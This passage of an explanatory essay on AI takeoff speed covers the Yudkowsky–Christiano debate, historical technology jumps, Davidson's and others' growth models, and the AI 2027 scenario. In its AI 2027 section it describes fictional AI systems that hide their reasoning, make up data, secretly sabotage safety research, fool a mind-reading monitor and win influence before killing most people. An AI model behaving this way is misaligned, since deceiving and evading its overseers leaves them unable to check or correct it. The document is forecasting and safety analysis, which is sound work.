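Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. According to Alexander, the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. As Yudkowsky puts it, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology, but they have far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

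Humans and chimpanzees split from their common ancestor seven million years ago, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of the time between AI's founding conference in the mid-1950s and 2021 is about one year. The calculation is Alexander's own, and he calls the comparison very forced. If it held, AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level in a year, too quickly for a four-year doubling of output to come first.

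Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, so a small change could make them much better at it. Alexander compares this to a company that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. On this argument, AI developers would probably find such changes early, while their systems are still weak.

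Yudkowsky replies that evolution wasn't selecting humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also build a reactor. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, so he argues that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up a huge range of new tasks at once. Developers might come across a similar change, whatever they are aiming for. He accepts that progress could look different when people deliberately aim for generality. In 2021 he also thought that AI training was finding a shallower kind of generality than evolution had, by memorising patterns from huge amounts of data.

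Yudkowsky's reply shows that a small change in design can produce a very large change in ability, at least in brains. Christiano's answer gives a good reason not to infer the timing of AI progress from that of human evolution. Neither argument establishes whether developers will find the important changes one at a time or miss them until their systems are already dangerous. Language models have since become useful well before becoming overwhelming, which is closer to what Christiano expected. Yudkowsky could still say that the deeper kind of generality has yet to arrive.

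### Jumps in the history of technology

Both men argue from past inventions, so it helps to know how often technology has jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to chess programs. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years it actually took. Suppose a record stands at 600 and usually rises by 2 a year, and five years later somebody reaches 800. The gain of 200 would normally take 100 years, so the jump is 95 years.

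They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, and 39 of these were at least a hundred years. Many were in patchy data where the earlier trend was unclear. Ten events produced a jump of over a century that clearly broke with the trend:

| Event | What jumped | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 years |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 years |
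| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by an object | 227 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 years |
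| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 years |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

At least one jump of this kind appeared in 32% of the trends. But the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound. In a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, one of them explains that the 32% is a share of cases that had already passed a first round of checks, which makes it weak evidence about technology in general.

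The first transatlantic flight fits Yudkowsky's argument particularly well. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. If the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had had the range, its speed of 30 miles per hour would have put it only six years ahead of the trend for ships. The first aeroplane to make the crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Speed and range had both improved gradually, but together they put the record more than three centuries ahead of the trend.

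Other findings support Christiano's view. Jumps were much more common in features of products, such as a ship's size, than in other measures, averaging 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to reliably hit targets smaller than a city. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. This roughly fits the idea that progress is smoother in the things people care about most, though Grace leaves open whether more effort makes jumps less likely. Both AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, were smooth.

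The survey supports a low initial estimate of the probability of a large jump in any particular measure of AI. It doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's view, because takeoff could depend on a threshold that nobody is measuring. Grace also found that a jump often marks the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of these, at least one such change coincided with a jump. If AI did jump, its progress would probably be faster afterwards too.

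### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano expected steady growth, and Yudkowsky expected fairly steady growth until the world ended, so their forecasts were similar for most of the years before then. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky should not keep saying events had proved him right without stating in advance what he expected.

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a small disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem at any of the contests in that period. He said a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30%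 to 50%, but by less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal-level scores on the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Each model scored 35 out of 42 points by solving the first five of the six problems.

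Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability Christiano had. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now, on this evidence alone, trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favored Christiano by a factor of only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano accepted that it would be reasonable to adjust by much less, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

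The result also depended on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the Olympiad normally has two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had only one, which was exceptionally hard. The other five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. A year earlier, Google's AlphaProof system had solved four of six problems, including one harder than any solved by the AI systems that won gold in 2025. Epoch AI saw the gold medals mainly as a gain in reliability.

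Christiano had said beforehand that the bet would reveal little about whether progress is continuous, because few people had worked on automated proof and there was almost no trend to extend. He was wrong about how soon AI would be this good at mathematics. This error is a reason to trust his predicted dates less, but it is weak evidence that the next improvement will be abrupt.

### The last stage people can follow

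If Yudkowsky is right, the last stage of AI that people understand may look much like the stages before it. Someone watching only the instruments on Fermi's reactor in Chicago would have seen the neutron level rise and flatten after every pull of the control rod, and would have had no reason to expect the next pull to be different. Fermi expected the change because he had a theory he could use to calculate the threshold. Grace thinks people could also have foreseen the jump that intercontinental missiles brought, since rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and anyone could calculate the speed a rocket needed to cross an ocean. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that nobody understood intelligence well enough for a calculation like Fermi's.

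In this scenario, people lose foresight first, perhaps without noticing. They might still be able to explain many results and keep up with new products when AI reaches the threshold. It is harder to say whether they could still check the AI's behaviour. Yudkowsky imagines an early system that partly understands its situation and avoids some of the things its operators would object to. The operators are pleased because the AI seems to have learned what they want, but their checks would be getting less reliable as the results improved.

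In Christiano's scenario, people find it harder to keep up for several years before the end, so they can at least tell that something is wrong. Yudkowsky doubts that even this warning would help much. He says that during the Covid pandemic, governments could see what was happening and still let drug regulators work at their usual pace, and that rich countries stopped hurrying to build vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

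## Davidson's model: from a fifth of all tasks to all of them in a few years

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how long the stage between useful AI and overwhelming AI would last, but neither had a detailed way to calculate it. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy offers one. In his compute-centric model, an AI system's ability depends on how much computing goes into training it and how good the algorithms are. Davidson combines the two into one quantity, effective compute. If a company uses twice as many chips and also finds a training method that needs half as much computing for the same result, its effective compute rises fourfold.

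### How the model works

The model goes through the same steps over and over:

1. Companies and governments spend money on chips, on research into better chips, and on research into better software. They spend more as AI becomes more useful.
2. The research makes computing cheaper and algorithms more efficient, although each improvement takes more work to find than the one before.
3. More chips, better chips and better algorithms raise the effective compute of the largest training run.
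4. The effective compute of that run determines what share of all mental tasks AI can readily do, with each task weighted by its economic value.
5. AI takes on these tasks, including tasks in chip and software research. Output and research both speed up, and the next round starts with more money and more labour.

Step 4 depends on two guesses. One is how much computing it would take to train AI that can do every mental task. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ arithmetic operations using 2020 algorithms, and he was very unsure of it. The other is how much less computing it would take to train AI that can do 20% of the tasks. His best guess was 10,000 times less.

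Given this gap, the length of the takeoff depends on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson expected it to grow more than fivefold a year once AI could do a fifth of all tasks, and thought it might grow 100-fold. A 10,000-fold increase takes almost six years at the first rate and two years at the second. This calculation assumes continuous growth. Davidson gave only about a 6% chance of a substantial discontinuity around human level, but even if progress was continuous, he gave a 15% chance that the takeoff would last less than a year.

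AI itself drives part of the growth. Davidson thought that by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's mental tasks, it would be doing at least 20% of those in AI research, which would make research about 1.3 times as fast. At 40%, research would be about 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, this feedback shortened the takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

The size of the gap is much harder to defend than the rest. Davidson compared chimpanzees with humans to argue that it could be small. The human brain has about three times as many connections as the chimpanzee brain, and making an AI model three times as large, with training data to match, takes only about ten times as much computing. If chimpanzees could not do even 20% of human tasks, the gap might be a factor of ten. Jobs are also hard to automate partially. Companies usually need decades to rearrange work so that a machine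 can do a fifth of it, and a quick takeoff would not give them that long. An AI that can do a fifth of a job without that rearranging may be close to doing all of it.

On the other hand, machines become good at some tasks long before others. Davidson points out that people may already have automated over 80% of the mental tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that got them nowhere near automating the rest. AI could likewise automate most of the tasks of 2020 and still be far from automating the rest. This seems the stronger consideration, because the comparison with chimpanzees treats intelligence as a single scale and so ignores this unevenness.

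### The probabilities of 2023

Davidson gave these probabilities for the time it would take AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, assuming that it got there by 2100:

| Length of takeoff | Mental tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

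The takeoff looks longer when measured in AI research because the measurement starts earlier. Davidson expected AI companies to automate their own work before most other work. AI would therefore be able to do 20% of AI research tasks while progress was still fairly ordinary, and the measured takeoff would include those slow early years. By the time AI could do 20% of the tasks in the whole economy, it would already be doing a larger share of AI research, and progress would have sped up.

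These figures rest on what Davidson thought in early 2023, which was that AI could not yet readily do even 1% of the economy's tasks and that AGI was unlikely before 2030. If training AGI took 10³¹ operations instead of 10³⁶, he would put 40% on a takeoff of under a year, 70% on under three years and 90% on under ten. If AGI is close, the gap between today's AI and AGI can't be very large, so the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them can't be very large either. Anyone who uses this model and now expects AGI within two years should also expect a fast takeoff.

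The model also quantifies Raemon's suspicion that a gradual takeoff reaches AGI sooner. For a fixed difficulty of AGI, making the takeoff two years shorter delayed AGI by three years, because AI started helping with research later.

Davidson expected the use of AI to lag behind what it could do. Use would take perhaps ten years to go from 20% of tasks to over 95%, while ability would take about three. Companies are slow to change, workers would resist, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions even to a system with a good record. He expected much less delay in AI research, where the companies that build the systems can put them to work at once. The economy might therefore look fairly normal while AI research was changing completely.

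### A model with more economics

The research organisation Epoch AI, which built the interactive version of Davidson's model, later published *GATE* (2025), a simulator that models the economy more fully. One part turns investment into effective compute. Another turns effective compute into automation, by increasing the number of tasks AI can do and supplying more digital workers for each. The last part turns automation into output, some of which goes back into chips and research.

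In this simulator, building chip factories and data centres quickly costs more than building them slowly. Users can add limits on energy or on a resource, such as land, that investment can't increase. They can also choose whether the workers whose tasks AI takes over all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave work for good, though the real outcome is presumably somewhere in between.

The investor in *GATE* is an imaginary planner who knows the future and tries to give people as much consumption as possible over time. If the planner sees that AI will pay off enormously in ten years, it starts building now. Real investors can't see this, so an optional setting lets the planner start out unsure how much computing power automation needs and learn from results. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation.

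The simulator leaves out shortages of training data and technological progress outside AI. Its list of tasks is fixed, so no new kinds of job appear. It is more useful for showing which assumptions lead to rapid growth than for predicting whether rapid growth will happen.

### The software loop

Chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can use a better algorithm almost as soon as someone finds it. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson therefore ask what would happen if AI did all AI research and the number of chips stayed the same, so that progress could come only from software.

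Let *S* be the level of software, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let *I* be all the research effort spent so far. The model assumes that

*S* is proportional to *I*^*r*

The number *r*, the returns to software research, is how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as good.

To double *S*, researchers have to multiply *I* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But the researchers are now AI systems, and when software is twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The effort arrives twice as fast, so

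time for one doubling / time for the doubling before = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

When *r* is above 1, this ratio is below 1, so each doubling is quicker than the last, while an *r* below 1 makes each doubling slower. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

| *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% as long | 5 days | 13 months |
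| 1.2 | 89% as long | 6 weeks | 25 months |
| 1 | just as long | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 119% as long | 19 months | 98 months |

After ten doublings, the same chips do 1,024 times as much work. Even at *r* = 0.8, this takes only about eight years, so progress that slows down because *r* is below 1 can still be fast by ordinary standards.

At *r* = 2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into the first 14 months, which is impossible, so it must stop working at some point. A chip can do only so many operations a second, and even the best possible algorithm needs some of them, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. Nobody knows how far away the limit on progress is. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that it could be well below perfect reasoning. Progress might stop at the best that neural networks can do, or earlier because nobody has the training data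 for some subjects.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden add to the model how far software is from its ceiling and how much effort is wasted when many researchers work at once. They estimate a probability of about 60% that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Years of progress are measured at the recent pace, which came from both chips and software.

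### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For example, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that each year AI systems became about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading AI companies became about 2.4 times as large. Dividing the logarithm of the first number by the logarithm of the second gives an *r* of 1.07.

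Other estimates fall on both sides of 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) had earlier estimated 0.83 for chess programs. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take about 14 months at the highest of these central estimates and almost seven years at the lowest.

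Ho and Whitfill blame the disagreement among experts on flawed data and models. They measured research effort by counting people who had published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list several other problems in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* All the estimates come from a period when companies were also buying far more chips, so some of the progress credited to software may have needed those chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make them too low. The formulas have a track record only at growth rates of a few per cent a year.

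Chan and colleagues still think the evidence points towards acceleration. They average the results for three fields and calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace about 17 months after AI takes over all AI research, if nothing else slowed it down.

The 17 months also depend on λ, which gets much less attention than *r*. In Chan and colleagues' version of the model, doubling the number of researchers at work multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time partly repeat one another's work. The average λ in this version is 1.40, so twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. If *r* stays the same, the calculation gives about 23 months when λ is 1 and about 44 when λ is 0.5. So people who agree on *r*, which determines whether progress speeds up, could still disagree by years about how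 soon the speed-up matters.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, most of the researchers at a company with a million brilliant AI researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through the usual economic version of this objection. Let *L* be research labour and *C* be computing for experiments, both measured so that today's level is 1. With equal weights, a standard formula for the pace of research is

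pace = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how well labour can replace computing. When it is negative, neither can fully replace the other. If *C* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, the pace of software progress approaches 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, this limit is 32, so unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress at most about thirty times as fast. The limit is 4 at ρ = −0.5 and 1,024 at ρ = −0.1.

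A small change in ρ thus makes the difference between a modest speed-up and an enormous one, and nobody has measured ρ well. According to Tadepalli, published estimates range from labour being no substitute for computing to its being a good one. Even if the speed-up were limited to thirty times, a year's progress would take 12 days.

One answer to the objection is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. Researchers could also design their experiments more carefully and learn more from each one.

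This works if small experiments are enough. But suppose a useful test has to be 1% of the size of the company's largest training run, and the largest run uses all the chips available. When algorithms improve, the company trains a more powerful model with the same chips, and the test has to become more powerful too, so the company can still run only as many tests as before. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in this way.

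There is some evidence that they do. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and test. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in little runs, so a researcher with few chips might have passed it over. But researchers have already learned to predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and AI systems might get better at this. Of the objections to a software explosion, this one seems the most likely to be right, and AI companies could do a lot to settle it by publishing how large their useful experiments are.

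### Training takes time

The formula for *S* treats progress as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. A company trains a model, uses it to design the next one, and trains that. The largest training runs can take three months or more, so if every improvement needed a new run, the cycle could repeat only about four times a year.

Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and shows that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many trips can happen before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, however large, so ability is still finite on that date.

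In an example he takes from computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. But if a factory needs at least a month to produce a new chip, no doubling can take less than a month.

This rules out infinity, but it doesn't make the process slow. In the *r* = 2 case from the table, if no doubling can take less than a month, ten doublings take 16 months instead of 13, and software keeps doubling every month after that. Ord expects a similar pattern if AI takes over AI research, with growth speeding up while AI shortens the loop, continuing at a steady but very fast rate once the loop can get no shorter, and leveling off near a ceiling. He adds that AI could be dangerous even without an explosion, since making research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year.

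Companies can also avoid long training runs by continuing to improve a model after its main training, or by using more efficient algorithms to train an equally capable model in less time. The limits of both methods are unclear.

Ord concludes that finding *r* above 1 today is only limited evidence that growth will explode, because that depends on how the returns behave over the whole path. Small differences in returns near the threshold also lead to very different futures, and the best estimates of *r* are close to the threshold, with wide ranges on both sides.

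### Hard tasks hold back the rest

Eth and Davidson start from the point when AI does all AI research. Before then, people still do some of the tasks, and their slowness could limit the overall pace. Jones and Tonetti make this argument about the whole economy, and Tadepalli applies it to AI research.

Tadepalli objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, how much research AI does with a given amount of computing, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. He shows that progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if both improve fast enough.

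Suppose only efficiency improves. AI then does its own tasks almost instantly, and everyone waits for the people who do the rest. If *a* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how well one task can make up for another, the most that unlimited AI labour can do is to multiply the research output of people working alone by

1 / (1 − *a*)^(1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli uses the σ of 0.61 from *GATE*. At that value, research output can rise at most 6-fold when half the tasks are automated, and about 370-fold when 90% are. The tasks people still do can therefore hold back research a great deal even when they are a small part of it, but the limit rises very quickly as the last tasks are automated.

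Now suppose only capability improves. AI can do more kinds of task, but the chips can still do only the same total amount of work, so the company divides that work among more kinds of task.

Tadepalli measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. About 46% of the growth in time horizons came from software, and only this part counts when chips are fixed.

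An explosion requires both measures of progress to exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both measures exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

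If this is right, whether an explosion happens depends on how quickly AI is getting cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. This is a little surprising, since most public discussion is about new AI capabilities. But the model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely, and AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make one more likely. It also assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks, so it doesn't apply to a company that has automated all of them.

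### Beyond the last human task

All of these models compare AI with a list of tasks that people do, and Davidson's scale ends when AI can do 100% of them. He guessed that superintelligence would follow in less than a year, mainly because so much AI labour would be available for research. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's chips alone could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. We can't predict from this estimate what they would discover.

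The software loop has the same gap. When *S* doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of a system, and the formula is the same whether the extra copies do routine coding or invent a new branch of mathematics. Tadepalli treats choosing research directions better than any person as doing a human task more efficiently. Ord says that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion" and that a real model of an intelligence explosion doesn't yet exist. Part of the problem is that nobody knows how to quantify intelligence. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at tasks like those in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples, or at anything else the test left out.

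These models best describe people's ability to keep up with AI's work. If one person could review an AI researcher's daily work in an hour, reviewing the work of 20 million AI researchers would take two and a half million people working eight-hour days. The companies employ thousands, so they would have to sample the work or let AI do most of the reviewing. Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

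Davidson's reasons for expecting uneven progress also suggest when AI's work would become difficult to check. He expects AI to do well early at tasks where a right answer is easier to recognise than to find, because developers can train on such tasks and users can trust the results. The tasks left until last would include many whose results people find hard to judge, such as deciding whether a research programme is worth ten years of work. In his model, AI takes over these tasks when progress is fastest. By then, people would be doing less research themselves, and Chan and colleagues worry that people would lose the expertise needed to notice mistakes.

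## AI 2027: gradual progress inside one company that outsiders barely see

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes takeoff as a story with dates, whereas Davidson described it as a set of growth rates. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, from the clumsy AI agents of mid-2025 to superintelligence in December 2027. Each AI system grows out of the previous one without a large jump, but most of the progress happens out of public view.

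### From coding assistant to superintelligence

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. A speed-up of 3 means the company makes as much progress on its software in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. This includes time spent waiting for experiments but leaves out progress from adding chips. AI 2027 attributes about half of recent AI progress to chips, so a tenfold speed-up in software research makes AI improve only about five times as fast overall.

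| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Speed of software research |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a coding assistant | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best engineers at running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, with more training | 10 times |
| August 2027 | The first superhuman AI researcher | 25 times |
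| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

Agent-1 can code in practically every programming language but is bad at long tasks, so it needs careful management. OpenBrain uses it to help make the training data for Agent-2. Agent-2 never finishes training, because the company updates it every day on data the previous day's version produced.

Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then help find better training methods. In one of these methods, the company lets a model think for a long time, or runs many copies on the same problem, and keeps the best answers. It then trains a new model to reach answers of that quality quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. The result is Agent-3, which can do any coding task at the company as well as its best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 top coders working at thirty times human speed.

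All this labour makes research only four times as fast. Code now takes very little time to write, but experiments still take time to run, and people still decide which ones are worth running. OpenBrain therefore uses Agent-3 to build exercises that teach this judgement, which AI researchers call research taste. As Agent-3's taste improves, the company learns more from each experiment, so it makes faster progress with the same chips. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think roughly 50 times as fast as people, so each does about a year's worth of thinking every week.

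Agent-4 works out how its own neural network functions and rewrites much of it as efficient code. This produces Agent-5 in November, and superintelligence follows in December.

### What the staff stop understanding

OpenBrain's researchers can never fully explain their models, because nobody can look inside one and see whether it is honest or has only learned to seem honest. Until March 2027, they can read the reasoning that the models write in English. Agent-3 no longer needs to write its thoughts down, because it can feed its internal state back into itself. A piece of text chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000). The internal state consists of thousands of numbers and could carry more than a thousand times as much. Researchers now have to ask Agent-3 to summarise its thoughts, or try to interpret the numbers themselves.

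AI 2027 says that, to its authors' knowledge, no leading company had adopted this method by April 2025, and guesses that this was because it made training too inefficient. It expects the tradeoff to look much better by April 2027. It also says its story would be importantly different and more optimistic if the first models to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English.

In April 2027, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one, so they leave much of the monitoring to Agent-2, which is less capable than Agent-3. Researchers can still tell honest answers from dishonest ones on well-defined machine learning problems, but are less sure on others. When Agent-3 stops making up data, they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. By September, Agent-3 can't read Agent-4's thoughts, just as people can't read Agent-3's. In November, staff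 can still read all the code but can't understand it. Agent-5 has also given them a tool for reading its thoughts, which works in every test but falsely reports that those thoughts are harmless.

By June, people can no longer keep up. When researchers suggest an idea, the AI often responds with a report showing that it tested the idea three weeks earlier. The best researchers work in shifts around the clock and still wake up to another week's worth of progress. Even so, research would be only half as fast without people.

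The last thing the staff lose is the ability to predict what their AI will do, and they don't notice losing it. OpenBrain expects Agent-4 to do its assigned work, and it mostly does. In September, Agent-3 finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging safety research, but the evidence is inconclusive. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. AI then runs more and more of the economy and the military, and people trust it more with each week that passes without trouble, until it kills almost everyone in 2030.

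In the other, better ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain builds a model that has to reason in English. People can follow its plans again, but it makes research only 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The company uses what it learns to build trustworthy successors and reaches superintelligence in April 2028. By then, AI has written most of the evidence that the AI is safe, and the staff are slowly learning from it while its research moves further ahead of them. People therefore regain the ability to explain and check AI for only a few months.

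In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked co-author Eli Lifland why AI 2027 has two endings. Lifland said the team had tried to write an ending in which people had much longer to solve the safety problem, but couldn't make the international politics realistic.

### What outsiders see

The public gets Agent-1 in early 2026 and a cheaper version later that year. OpenBrain does not release Agent-2, and at first only about 200 employees, 50 officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. In July 2027, the company announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a small version of Agent-3. In October, the public learns about Agent-4 from a leak to the *New York Times*.

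If research in July goes at the same speed as in June, OpenBrain makes about seven years' worth of ordinary software progress from July through September. Its own graphs rise quickly but smoothly. Newspaper readers hear about all three months at once, so for them the progress is a seven-year jump by Grace's measure of discontinuities.

The economy changes late as well. In October 2027, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. In 2028, AI directs the construction of robot factories, and the robot economy doubles in less than a year. This leaves little time beforehand for world output to double over four years, so the scenario is probably a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though its progress is continuous.

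Outsiders can't predict what comes next because OpenBrain doesn't tell them what it has built, and eventually even its staff can't, because they no longer understand their own systems. Disclosure rules could help with the secrecy, but not much with the staff's lack of understanding.

The secrecy also depends on OpenBrain's lead. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimates that the leading American company was actually only zero to two months ahead. A company with such a small lead would probably find it harder to withhold its best model for half a year, since customers could go to a rival. It would also find it harder to pause.

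### Writing about minds abler than one's own

AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than beyond that. Until then, it mostly extends existing trends in computing, algorithms and test scores. In 2027, AI in the scenario begins to change those trends by speeding up research, and small errors in the forecast compound. AI 2027 says the events of that year could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower than in the story.

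From October 2027, the scenario also depends on guesses about the strategy of AI systems more capable than any person, which AI 2027 compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It describes the moves anyway because a story that ended with "the AI finds a way to win" would teach readers little. Working through the details and playing out the situation in exercises helped clarify what each side could do. The details also let critics point to the step where they disagree. AI 2027 tries not to rely on superhuman tricks. Agent-5 gains influence through ordinary lobbying and office politics, and AI 2027 suggests the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist.

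These are good reasons to write such a story, but they don't make any particular event in it likely. People who play a grandmaster can be fairly sure they will lose without knowing how. Similarly, the claim that people would struggle to control Agent-5 is much more credible than the claim that it would use biological weapons in 2030. Lifland told Filan that he saw perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of an AI having the goals the story assigns to it, though the team thought them as good a guess as any.

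Lifland also explained why AI 2027 doesn't show the most likely event every month. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any one month is that it won't happen. But over two years, the chance of it happening at least once is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. A story made only of likely months would be too calm, and he thinks AI 2027 was probably too calm as well.

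### Kokotajlo's earlier forecast

Kokotajlo had used the same method in his August 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", written more than a year before ChatGPT. He described a plausible 2022, then a plausible 2023 that could follow from it, and so on. Collier (2026) reviewed the results with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Kokotajlo predicted that models would write "notes to self" while working on a problem, as they now do in their reasoning records. He expected developers to combine models into "bureaucracies" in which the models check one another's work, much like today's teams of agents. He also expected useful AI assistants by 2026. He foresaw American limits on chip exports to China, but expected them in 2024 rather than 2022. He underestimated chatbot use, predicting hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026.

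His biggest mistake was predicting that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet, with liberals and conservatives using separate technology. He also expected companies to build chip factories faster than they did, and developers to train agents largely on games, but they mostly used coding, mathematics and web research.

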